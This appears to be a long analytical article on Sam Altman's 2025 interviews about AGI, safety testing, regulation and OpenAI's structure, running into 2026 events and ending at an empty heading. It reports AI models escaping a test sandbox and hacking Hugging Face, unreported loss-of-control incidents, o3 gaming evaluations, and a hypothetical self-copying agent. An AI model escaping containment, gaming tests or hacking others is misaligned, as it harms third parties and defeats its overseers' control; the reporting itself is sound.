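# Sam Altman's 2025 interviews on AGI, safety and OpenAI's restructuring

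## What Altman had said before, and the Stratechery interview of March 2025

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2025 he gave a series of long interviews about how near artificial general intelligence (AGI) was, what might go wrong with it, and why OpenAI wanted a different legal structure. AGI broadly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can.

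Altman ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, and in 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab with nearly $1 billion in funding. The founders' announcement, which The Next Web quoted at the time, described both the possible benefits of human-level AI and the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". By 2019 the lab needed far more money for computing, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. This cap was loose, since by TechCrunch's calculation a $10 million investment would reach it only after returning $1 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

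In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman on a video call and announced it immediately afterwards, accusing him of not being candid with its members. He returned within days. In *Reflections* (2025), a post on his personal blog, Altman called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

In May 2023, Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee, where Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors to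 check compliance. He told another senator that the licences were meant for systems on the way to AGI, not for the models of 2023.

In a September 2024 essay, Altman wrote that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, was possible "in a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is just under fourteen, which gives a range from 2030 to 2038.

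The *Reflections* post, which VentureBeat (2025) dated to January 5, went further. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" in the traditional sense and was turning its aim to superintelligence. He expected that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, might "join the workforce" during 2025. OpenAI had described AGI in more than one way. Time gave its historical definition as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", while VentureBeat quoted another OpenAI wording, AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman told his followers to lower their expectations.

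### The seven interviews

| Interview | Host | Date in 2025 | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratechery | Ben Thompson | March 20 | Readers of a newsletter on the business strategy of technology companies |
| TED2025 | Chris Anderson | April | A conference hall, then the general public online |
| Uncapped | Jack Altman, his brother | June | Start-up founders and investors |
| The OpenAI Podcast | Andrew Mayne | June | Followers of OpenAI, which produces the show |
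| Hard Fork Live | Kevin Roose and Casey Newton | June | The live audience of a New York Times technology podcast |
| This Past Weekend | Theo Von | July | The mass audience of a comedian's podcast |
| BG2 | Brad Gerstner, with Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella as fellow guest | October | Technology investors |

In January 2025, Altman said on the psychologist Adam Grant's podcast that "eventually, I think the whole economy transforms" (Fortune, 2025), and that people would find new jobs as they always had.

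### AGI as a devalued word

Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* is the publication's own transcript, lightly edited for clarity. Thompson had argued since soon after ChatGPT's launch that OpenAI was an accidental consumer technology company, and most of his questions followed from that view, covering advertising, subscriptions and whether to keep serving outside developers. Altman went along with the thesis a little ruefully. He said he had wanted to run an AGI research lab and had not thought he was signing up to run a big consumer internet company.

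The definition of AGI came up only near the end. Thompson said OpenAI had offered many definitions and asked for the current one. Altman did not give one. He replied that the term had a "fuzzy boundary" and had become "almost completely devalued". He said some people defined it by a share of the economy's work, and others as a system that does many things well, makes no silly mistakes, or can improve itself. He thought AI already met many people's definitions, particularly if you could bring someone forward from 2020 and show them the systems of 2025.

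So Thompson supplied a definition himself. He asked what an agent was, and Altman described something that could work autonomously and "do a real chunk of work for you". Thompson considered that AGI. By his definition, a system given a goal in one job, such as coding, would consistently reach it by figuring out the intervening steps, whereas the models of early 2025 still needed a person to guide them. He reserved "superintelligence" for a system that can do any job. Altman objected that such an agent might be good at only some class of tasks, then partly withdrew the objection by remarking that some employees are like that too. Thompson said that a great autonomous coding agent would count as OpenAI having made AGI, and admitted that this was a much lower bar than the word used to imply.

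Altman's objection is a good one. OpenAI's historical definition requires the ability to do most economically valuable work, and programming is one occupation among thousands, so an agent could pass Thompson's test and fall far short of OpenAI's. But Altman never told Thompson which standard he would hold himself to, even though he had announced in a January post, less than three months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense. If he thinks the word has lost its meaning, he should tell listeners what the traditional definition is so they can check that claim. Thompson did not bring up the post. Later in 2025 Altman still objected to the word, calling AGI "not a super-useful term", according to Glenn Lockwood, who keeps notes on AGI predictions.

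Altman was more concrete about what the technology could not yet do. He guessed that AI already wrote more than half the code at many companies, but said the big change would come with agentic coding, "which no one's doing for real yet". Asked whether the obstacle was the product or the model, he said it was the model, and that OpenAI needed "a little longer". He also said AI had not made scientific discoveries of its own because the models "just aren't smart enough yet", though scientists had told him it sped up theirs. Both answers are much more sober than the January post, and later events could test both.

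### Why a website might be worth more than the best model

Thompson asked Altman which would be more valuable in five years: a site with a billion daily users that never has to pay to attract them, or the state-of-the-art model. "The 1-billion user site I think," Altman answered.

He based this view on a comparison with the transistor, the tiny switch inside every computer chip. Many firms learned to make transistors, the price collapsed, and they ended up in almost every machine. Companies then gained an edge only through what they built with transistors. Altman expected AGI to be plentiful and cheap too. It would "diffuse into everything", and by itself it would "not be a differentiator".

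Altman saw strategic advantage in the giant internet company, which would offer several services on the scale of ChatGPT in one subscription, plus a personal AI that users could carry with them when they signed in to other sites. He also saw it in the chips, data centres and energy needed to run models cheaply, and in "the best research". He said most models would soon become interchangeable commodities, "except the very, very leading edge". That exception is hard to reconcile with the comparison with the transistor, because if the leading model keeps its value, at least the newest intelligence is not much like a transistor.

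The timing helps explain the answer, because it was reasonable then to doubt that anyone could charge much for a model alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently put a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) into a free product, and Thompson mentioned that LG had released a new model that same day. Altman also expected the economic effects to arrive gradually. His instinct was that AI "seeps through the economy", eating things "little by little and then faster and faster". He had seen a similar pattern in how the public reacted to OpenAI's releases, melting down over each one and then asking two weeks later where the next version was.

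### Safety, with and without regulation

Risk first came up in the discussion of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI had held back the full version in 2019, saying that people might misuse it. Altman told Thompson that the model was probably "totally safe", but that OpenAI had not known this at the time and had wanted society to come along with it. "I totally regret some of the language we used," he said. He could see why people had taken it for hype and fear-mongering, but denied that anyone had intended that.

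Thompson later called those worries "quaint" and asked what purpose it served to be "precious" about releases any more. Altman replied, "I still think there can be big risks in the future." He said OpenAI had been too conservative in the past, but that a little conservatism is "not a terrible thing" when you don't know. He then said the technology was going to spread everywhere, and asked "who cares?" whether it was OpenAI's model or somebody else's that did something bad. He said he would still like OpenAI to be as responsible as it could.

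Altman's "who cares?" is less callous in context. He was arguing that one company's restraint protects nobody if a rival will release the same capability anyway. But that argument supports rules that bind every leading developer at once, and a few minutes later Altman gave up on such rules.

Thompson suggested that OpenAI's calls for regulation looked like an attempt to shut out competitors. Altman answered that OpenAI had mostly asked for "some standard of safety testing" for frontier models, which would have affected OpenAI, Google and very few others. He still thought this was good policy, but he said that most of the world disagreed, that he was worried about regulatory capture himself, and that he no longer expected such testing to be required. "I think that's a little bit scary," he said, "but hopefully, we'll find our way through", and "probably it'll be fine. Not that many people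 want to destroy the world." He endorsed two measures Thompson proposed, a federal ban on state-level AI restrictions and a declaration that training on copyrighted material is fair use, saying they would be "very, very good".

This account understates OpenAI's past requests. Frontier testing was the mildest part of what Altman proposed to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023. He also called for independent audits and a licensing agency that could shut a developer out, a proposal he explicitly dropped at TED in April 2025.

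A bigger problem with the reassurance is that it applies only to misuse. That few people want to destroy the world is some comfort if the worry is a malicious person using AI as a tool. But it doesn't address loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop it, because that could happen without anyone wanting it. Altman knew the distinction. The test he had volunteered to the senators, whether a model can copy itself and escape, is a test for loss of control.

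Thompson came near the topic once. He asked whether teaching AIs to lie, by instructing them to conceal things from users, wasn't "a very big problem" for safety and alignment. Altman agreed in a word and then, without discussing the lying further, talked about a rival, xAI, whose hidden instructions to its chatbot had reportedly discouraged criticism of Elon Musk. He said that was stupid and embarrassing, but that the model was only trying to follow its instructions.

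### "Of course we would have set it up differently"

Thompson was blunter about the nonprofit. He asked whether altruism and the need to recruit against Google fully explained the structure, and whether it was now "a millstone around the company's neck". Altman said the founders had expected to publish research papers. They had no product, no revenue and no plan for either, and "literally had no idea we were ever going to become a company". With hindsight, he said, "of course we would have set it up differently." He added that people at the front of innovation make "a lot of dumb mistakes" because they are so deep in the fog of war.

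In 2023 Altman had given the senators another reason. He testified that OpenAI was an unusual company and that "we set it up that way because AI is an unusual technology." He said that a nonprofit governed it and that its charter committed it to safety and to spreading the benefits. The two accounts are partly compatible. Ignorance of the business to come may explain why OpenAI chose to be a nonprofit in 2015, and caution about AI may explain why the nonprofit kept control in 2019, when OpenAI knew it needed investors. But the accounts still differ on whether the structure was a safeguard or closer to an accident, which affects how much of it anyone should want to preserve. Thompson did not ask what Altman would have built instead.

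### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a closely followed newsletter on AI, harshly criticized the conversation because he thought neither man took AGI seriously. He said they discussed bundles, logins and ad revenue as though the most important technology in history were the next Facebook. He did give Altman credit for resisting Thompson's enthusiasm for advertising.

He thought the transistor comparison made no sense. He argued that there is no natural level called AGI that systems reach and then stay at, and that even at roughly human ability, it matters enormously which human a system matches and at which tasks. He also couldn't see why intelligence would spread into everything and leave the world looking much as it did before.

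Part of this goes too far. Altman never told Thompson that progress would level off, and he had exempted the leading edge from his prediction about commodities. Five years from the interview is also March 2030, almost exactly the early end of Morris's range for superintelligence, so the billion-user site could be the more valuable asset before superintelligence arrives. Even so, ranking a website above the best model is hard to reconcile with what Altman had written in January, that with superintelligence "we can do anything else" and that OpenAI "cannot be a normal company". Perhaps he answered in business terms because a business analyst was asking.

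Mowshowitz also wrote, incorrectly, that the downside risks of AI, including existential ones, were never discussed. Altman spoke of "big risks", called the absence of frontier testing scary and alluded to the destruction of the world. Mowshowitz himself quoted the "big risks" answer and judged it very good by the standards of 2025.

He was right, however, that there was no real discussion. Altman never said what the big risks were, and Thompson never asked. Thompson followed that answer with a question about Grok, xAI's chatbot, and whether ChatGPT should scold its users less. After "probably it'll be fine" he moved on to export controls and American dependence on Taiwan. At the 2023 hearing, by contrast, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and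 asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Blumenthal asked Altman to reply.

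## The TED interview of April 2025: agents, safety testing and slowing down

On April 11, 2025, three weeks after the Stratechery interview, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed Altman on stage at the TED conference. He asked about "the scariest thing that you've seen", a version of Blumenthal's earlier question. The recording, TED's *OpenAI's Sam Altman talks ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence* (2025), lasts 47 minutes. Anderson spent much of it on danger, power and trust, and he pressed Altman harder on safety than any of the other six hosts did. NPR later rebroadcast the conversation as *What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios*.

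### What ChatGPT still lacked

Anderson said ChatGPT already seemed like a general intelligence to him, and asked why it wasn't AGI. Altman was much more definite than he had been with Thompson. He said the current models were still "embarrassingly bad" at many things, and that even if OpenAI fixed those, the models wouldn't learn continuously, so they couldn't get better at something they were weak at. He said they also couldn't discover new science and update their understanding, or do all the knowledge work a person can do at a computer. For example, they couldn't take a task from someone's job and complete it by clicking around the internet, calling someone and looking at the person's files. Altman said he "might accept" the ability to do all such work as a definition of AGI, even in a system that couldn't teach itself anything new.

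That is a usable test, and an outsider could check it. But when Anderson asked whether OpenAI had a clear internal definition of AGI, and when it might get there, Altman joked that if you asked ten OpenAI researchers to define AGI, you'd get 14 definitions. Anderson found this worrying in a company whose mission was to reach AGI safely. Altman replied that he hadn't finished. He said models would keep getting more capable "on this long exponential", different people would call it AGI at different points, and the systems would then go far past all of those points. He said the important question was how to keep a system safe "through all of these steps and beyond".

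This makes sense, because a model might become dangerous at hacking long before it could do an accountant's job, and a safety plan that took effect only after somebody declared AGI would start too late. But Anderson had also asked when, and Altman gave no date. Later in the conversation he described OpenAI's goal as making and distributing AGI, so he still defined the company's purpose with the term he wanted people to stop arguing about.

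### "No, it kind of is"

On the scary moment, Altman said there had been "moments of awe", but that OpenAI did not secretly have a conscious model or one that could improve itself. He then named the big risks he had not specified to Thompson. People might misuse very powerful models for new kinds of bioterror, models might pose "a real cybersecurity challenge", or models might improve themselves in a way that led to "some sort of loss of control". He added that many people who talk about AI risk really mean disinformation, or models saying things they don't like.

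Anderson asked whether OpenAI checked for such dangers before a release. Altman said it did, and cited the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's document on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anderson then asked how many people had left the safety team, and why. Altman didn't know the number. He said people had different views about AI safety and pointed to OpenAI's track record, saying that about a tenth of the world used its systems and that the company was "very proud" of how safe they had been.

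Anderson said the track record wasn't really the issue. "No, it kind of is," Altman replied, according to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Future and Ethics*. The Singju Post's transcript garbles the interruption and merges it with Anderson's words. Anderson said the power of these systems was growing exponentially and people feared that "we may wake up one day and the world is ending". He said the important question was whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly if it saw a danger.

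Altman agreed that this was important and argued for iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models and learning about safety from how people use them. The company gets feedback "while the stakes are relatively low" and fixes the problems it finds, so safety work grows along with capability. He conceded that agents would bring "a whole big category of new things" to learn.

Public use does reveal problems that no laboratory would think to test for, but a safety record from chatbots is weak evidence about more capable systems. Anderson feared failures that earlier models were too weak to cause, so the absence of those failures doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards would prevent them. Iterative deployment also requires each new mistake to be small enough to recover from, and Altman gave no reason to think this would remain true as models became more capable. He never described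 the shutdown arrangements Anderson had asked about.

### Agents and the customer's trust

Anderson had tried to book a restaurant with Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, but stopped when it required his credit card. He said Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had told the same conference that agents were the thing to watch. Altman first compared this unease to the early days of online shopping, when his parents had convinced him that someone would steal his card number. But he agreed with the larger point and called AI systems clicking around the internet "the most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced", because a mistake does more harm once the AI has access to your computer and your information.

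Altman's reassurance was that OpenAI had a commercial reason to make its agents safe. "A good product is a safe product," he said, since nobody will use an agent that might empty their bank account or delete their data. By this reasoning, OpenAI could move only as fast as it could build agents that people trusted.

This works only when the customer is the one who gets hurt, and can tell. Someone committing fraud wants an agent that helps with it. Even an honest customer may never notice what an agent did to a stranger's computer, and a rare catastrophic fault won't put buyers off until it has happened. Customers' trust is also a weak check on a model that anyone can download and alter, and Altman had just promised an open model "near the frontier", accepting that people would use it in ways he might not like.

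Anderson gave the hypothetical example of a user who tells an agent to spread the message that some group of people is evil, and an agent that decides it must copy itself everywhere to do so. He asked whether OpenAI had red lines. Altman pointed to the Preparedness Framework again, said OpenAI would update it over time, and added, "I can tell from the conversation you're not a big AI fan." Anderson said he used AI every day.

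The update came within days. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported on April 16 that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. Propaganda was half of Anderson's example, which Altman had answered by pointing to the framework.

### From licensing to outside testing

Anderson asked whether Altman still believed in the licensing agency he had proposed to the Senate in 2023. Altman said he had "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought it "quite the right policy proposal". He did "very much still believe" that very advanced models needed external safety testing, perhaps under a framework the companies themselves put together. He said society should understand what companies were releasing and know when a model was getting close to a danger zone.

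After a bad test result, a licensing agency can stop the release, whereas an outside tester with no legal power can only report the problem and let the company decide. Altman didn't explain what he had learned about government that turned him against the agency. There are reasonable grounds for doubting such an agency, including the regulatory capture he had mentioned to Thompson, but he offered none of them on stage. Mowshowitz, who also reviewed this interview, appreciated that Altman had withdrawn the proposal openly but didn't believe his stated reason.

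That same morning, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) had summarized a Financial Times report that OpenAI now allowed days instead of months for safety tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this "reckless" when more caution was needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. OpenAI replied that it was still prioritizing safety, through automated tools and tests on near-final versions of its models.

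OpenAI's reply has some merit, since automation can shorten work that used to take weeks, and some testers did get more time. According to The Decoder, METR, an independent institute that evaluates AI models, had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release and caught it gaming tests in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. But testing a near-final version can miss later changes, and Mowshowitz argued that nobody can do this kind of testing properly in days.

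The report also weakened the argument Altman was making on stage, though Anderson didn't bring it up. OpenAI had built part of its track record under the slower procedure, so the record was poor evidence that the faster procedure was safe.

### Whether to slow down, and who decides

Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, had argued in his own TED talk that week that AI leaders all believed the race was inevitable, and that this belief was dangerous. Anderson asked whether these leaders could agree to slow down a bit. Altman said labs "slow things down all the time" because something isn't ready or isn't safe enough. He called the "crazy race" a caricature. He said most of the labs talked to each other, "with one exception", which he refused to name.

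This didn't answer the question. Harris was worried about the pressure the labs put on one another, and one company delaying one product does little to relieve it. Altman had described that pressure himself a few minutes earlier, when he said that AI was "going to happen", like a discovery in fundamental physics, and that people who met it with fear instead of caution would fall behind others who used it.

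He then said that OpenAI had become more permissive about violence and stereotypes in images, because users disliked the old limits and the company couldn't point to real-world harm. When Anderson suggested a small summit of ethicists and technologists to agree on safety lines, Altman said he would of course attend, but was "much more interested in what our hundreds of millions of users want". He said that "small elite summits" had decided too much in the past, and that AI could now talk to everybody on Earth and learn what they valued. The audience applauded. Anderson pointed out that the actions of hundreds of millions of people have often had unintended consequences. Altman said the same was true of a hundred people in a room, but he granted the point and said he hoped AI would help people make wiser choices.

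Asking users about the image rules is reasonable, since they know what offends them, but no poll can establish whether a model will evade the people running it. Mowshowitz rightly thought it absurd to describe work on an extremely difficult technical problem as a few privileged people making decisions in a room. Polling users would also leave out the nine in ten people worldwide who, by Altman's own figure, didn't use OpenAI's systems but would bear the risks too. Relying on AI to help people choose more wisely requires an AI they can already trust, which is what Anderson's summit would have been meant to secure.

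### The Ring of Power

Anderson had asked one of OpenAI's own models for the most penetrating question he could put to Altman. The question it generated was who had granted Altman the moral authority to reshape the destiny of the species, and how he was accountable if he was wrong. Altman said Anderson had been asking him versions of this for half an hour, and asked how Anderson would answer it.

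Later Anderson showed a picture of the Ring of Power from *The Lord of the Rings* and raised Elon Musk's claim that it had corrupted Altman, adding that one could say the same of Musk. Altman asked for an example. Anderson mentioned OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure, but immediately said he didn't think Altman was in it for the money. Anderson himself worried that competition made it impossible to develop AI at the right pace. He asked what it was like to have so much power, and Altman said it felt "shockingly, the same as before".

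Anderson then asked whether Altman would press a button that gave his baby son a wonderful life but carried a 10 percent chance of destroying him. "In the literal case, no," Altman said, and he didn't feel he was doing that with his work either. He said he had already cared about not destroying the world before he had a child, and Anderson didn't ask what he thought the real odds were.

Mowshowitz took up Altman's request for examples and offered eight. Half of them were about money and control:

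- OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit structure, and Altman, who had said he held no equity, now stood to receive a lot of it.
- The plan would take a huge share of the nonprofit's assets, which Mowshowitz called theft.
- Altman had said it was important that the board could fire him, then led a rebellion when it did.
- Most of the senior people who worried about existential risk had since left, in what Mowshowitz considered a purge.

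The others were about safety:

- Altman now talked as though existential risks did not exist, and had never delivered the computing power he promised to the team working on them.
- He had dropped his support for regulation, and OpenAI lobbied against bills such as California's SB 1047.
- OpenAI was cutting corners on safety.
- Altman kept saying that AGI would arrive without changing people's lives much.

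The claim that OpenAI broke its promise is well supported. The company had committed 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, but half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it. Altman himself stated the reversal on licensing.

Mowshowitz's claim about existential risk, as he worded it, is contradicted by the interview. Altman named loss of control on stage, though only in part of one sentence, and talked about systems doing things we don't totally understand. It would be fairer to say that he mentions the danger and then changes the subject. When Anderson returned to loss of control, with the shutdown question and the agent that copies itself, Altman talked about feedback from users, the framework and whether Anderson liked AI. His remarks were much milder than calling superhuman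 machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

I doubt that corruption is the best explanation for much of the list.

Any chief executive under the pressure Anderson described might have made many of the same choices. This isn't reassuring, because replacing Altman wouldn't remove the pressure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one. The company called the incident "an important moment for AI safety" (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026).

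Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and concluded that the intruders were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or its services, but acknowledged in an August report that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) includes both accounts.

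Neither of Altman's main reassurances at TED covers this case. Iterative deployment could not have caught the problem, because the agents broke out during testing, while the model was still unreleased. Customers' desire for a trustworthy product gave no protection either, because the victim was another company.

A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe posed an imminent risk to their states. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued. He alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it surrender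 any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, outsiders could see about a third of the track record Altman had asked them to judge the company by.

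### Altman's turn towards pacing

Altman had begun to talk about slowing AI development even before the break-in. In a June 2026 post, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. After the incident, TechCrunch quoted him as saying it might be time to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

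In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This training method uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman said in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*.

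The following month, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, warning that a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Altman responded, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). The next day he said that this would have a downside but would be worth it, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

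Seventeen months after Anderson asked whether rivals could agree to slow down, Altman said they should. He also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give external evaluators employee-level access, which would be a strong form of the outside testing he had favoured at TED. But the promise is voluntary, and the company can withdraw it. Competition law may also restrict labs that want to coordinate their pace, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver for that purpose. Berkowitz found it hard to imagine companies restraining themselves with so much money at stake, especially if they weren't sure their competitors would do the same.

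## June and July 2025: four conversations on superintelligence, jobs and privacy

On June 10, 2025, Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" on his blog. The singularity is the point at which AI progress becomes too fast to foresee what follows. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out new insights, but he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He described the same fast but smooth transition in the interviews he gave over the next six weeks.

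### Superintelligence as a machine that does science

Two of the four conversations were among friends. Altman's brother Jack, a venture investor, interviewed him on *Uncapped*, released on June 17. Altman made headlines by claiming that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Within about ten days, Meta had hired at least four people from OpenAI, including one who had helped build its o1 model, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*.

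The next day OpenAI (2025) released the first episode of its own podcast, hosted by former employee Andrew Mayne. Altman called AGI a moving target and said current systems had already met earlier definitions of it, according to the summary in BriefRead's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what’s next*. He reserved the term superintelligence for a system that could make scientific discoveries by itself. OpenAI hadn't figured out how to build one, he said, but it was growing more confident about which directions to pursue. He thought GPT-5 might come out that summer, and it came out in August.

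Whether AI had passed the earlier definitions depends on which ones Altman meant. By his own account, the 2025 models fell well short of the knowledge-work test he had tentatively accepted at TED.

The science test is more useful, because outsiders can check a discovery. But it sets a surprisingly low standard for superintelligence. Human scientists regularly make discoveries on their own, so a machine could pass without being more capable than they are. In September Altman set a higher standard. He told the German newspaper Die Welt that in "another couple of years" AI might plausibly make discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence, Fortune (2025) reported. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5 was the first moment when "you see a glimmer of AI doing new science" (Cowen (2025), in *My excellent Conversation with Sam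 Altman*). In April 2026, a colleague at an OpenAI event asked him why the company was suddenly talking so much about superintelligence, and he answered that "we believe we are very close now".

The following month an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, however you arrange points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof.

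The prediction about new science came true within the year the essay had named. Whether the result also counts as superintelligence depends on which of Altman's wordings you use. Eighty years of failed attempts suggest that the problem was very hard for people, but they can't show that people would never have solved it. Erdős also supplied the question, and coming up with questions is a large part of what scientists do. Mathematics is also the easiest science for a machine to do alone, because a proof doesn't need the laboratories and patients required for the "better treatments for diseases" that Altman hoped for on the podcast.

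### An early entrance

On June 24, nearly 700 people came to a theatre in San Francisco for the first live taping of Hard Fork. Its hosts are Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and works on the podcast as a contractor. Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, walked on stage several minutes early, while the hosts were still introducing the segment. Altman soon asked the hosts whether they were going to talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy".

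The Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had infringed its copyright in training their models. Its lawyers wanted OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's logs during the case. Altman complained on stage that this included conversations in private mode and those users had asked OpenAI to delete. He had called the demand an overreach on OpenAI's podcast the week before. Roose said that he and Newton were just journalists and had no part in the lawsuit. Altman still asked Roose what he thought of his employer's position, and Roose asked whether Altman was trying to get him fired. One of the hosts then remarked that it must be hard when someone does something with your data that you don't want, which was roughly the Times's complaint against OpenAI.

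Both sides had a point. People who delete a chat are not parties to the lawsuit and can reasonably expect it to disappear. But the case depends partly on whether ChatGPT reproduces copyrighted text, as Platformer noted, and a court can't determine that if OpenAI has deleted the answers. A sample of logs with names removed might have met both needs, but nobody on stage could negotiate one.

Newton came to think that Altman had entered early on purpose, to rattle the hosts. He wrote that after Altman's firing in 2023, people often said Altman told others what they wanted to hear, but that Altman was now happy to confront them. Newton concluded that "the only rules he is playing by these days are his own". Altman emailed that night to apologize for taking the joke too far. The hosts told listeners in their introduction to the Hard Fork episode that he said he had been "such an asshole".

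The evidence for a deliberate ambush is decent but incomplete. The hosts later concluded that nobody backstage had sent the guests out, but one guest said on stage that somebody had. The apology was for the teasing and doesn't settle whether the ambush was deliberate. Even if Altman planned it, embarrassing two podcasters is weak evidence about how he runs a company. The nonprofit's reduced control over him, which Newton also mentioned, is much better evidence.

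### Half of entry-level jobs

The hosts asked about a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Newton had told the audience that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic. Lightcap and Altman disagreed with Amodei.

"We have no evidence of this," said Lightcap, adding that he hoped a scientist would take an evidence-based approach. He said OpenAI worked with businesses of every kind and had not yet seen them replace entry-level workers wholesale. He called Microsoft Excel probably "the greatest job displacer of the 20th century" and thought worrying about it in advance would have been silly. In his experience, the workers who worried employers were those who had done a job in the same routine way for 30 years and didn't want to learn the new tools.

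Altman conceded that some whole categories of jobs might disappear, and that the change would probably come faster than earlier ones and be extremely painful for the people it affected. But he expected society's inertia to slow it, and he thought young people would do best because they were the most fluent with AI. He said some companies that had planned to hire fewer programmers now wanted more. They would make 100 times as much product with ten times as many people, and earn 30 times as much money even at lower prices.

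Those figures were only an illustration, but they show how much his optimism relies on demand. For a company to sell 100 times as much and earn 30 times as much, customers would have to respond to a 70 percent price cut by buying 100 times as much. This might happen with software for a while, since so much useful software hasn't been written yet. It is much harder to imagine for tax returns or legal contracts. If demand for those tripled while each worker produced ten times as much, most of the workers would lose their jobs.

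Lightcap's reply also did little to rebut Amodei's forecast, because the absence of mass replacement in June 2025 is weak evidence about 2030. Earlier in the same conversation, Lightcap had said that his own measure of business in the age of superintelligence was one person running a company with billions of dollars in revenue, without needing salespeople, engineers or accountants because the system could do their work. If such companies became common, they would cause the job losses he later dismissed.

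Altman made a similar argument to Mayne, saying that OpenAI would employ more people after AGI than before, and that each would be far more productive. OpenAI could well grow that way, but because it sells the tool, its own hiring is a poor guide to employment at the firms that buy it.

### Slow lawmakers and fragile users

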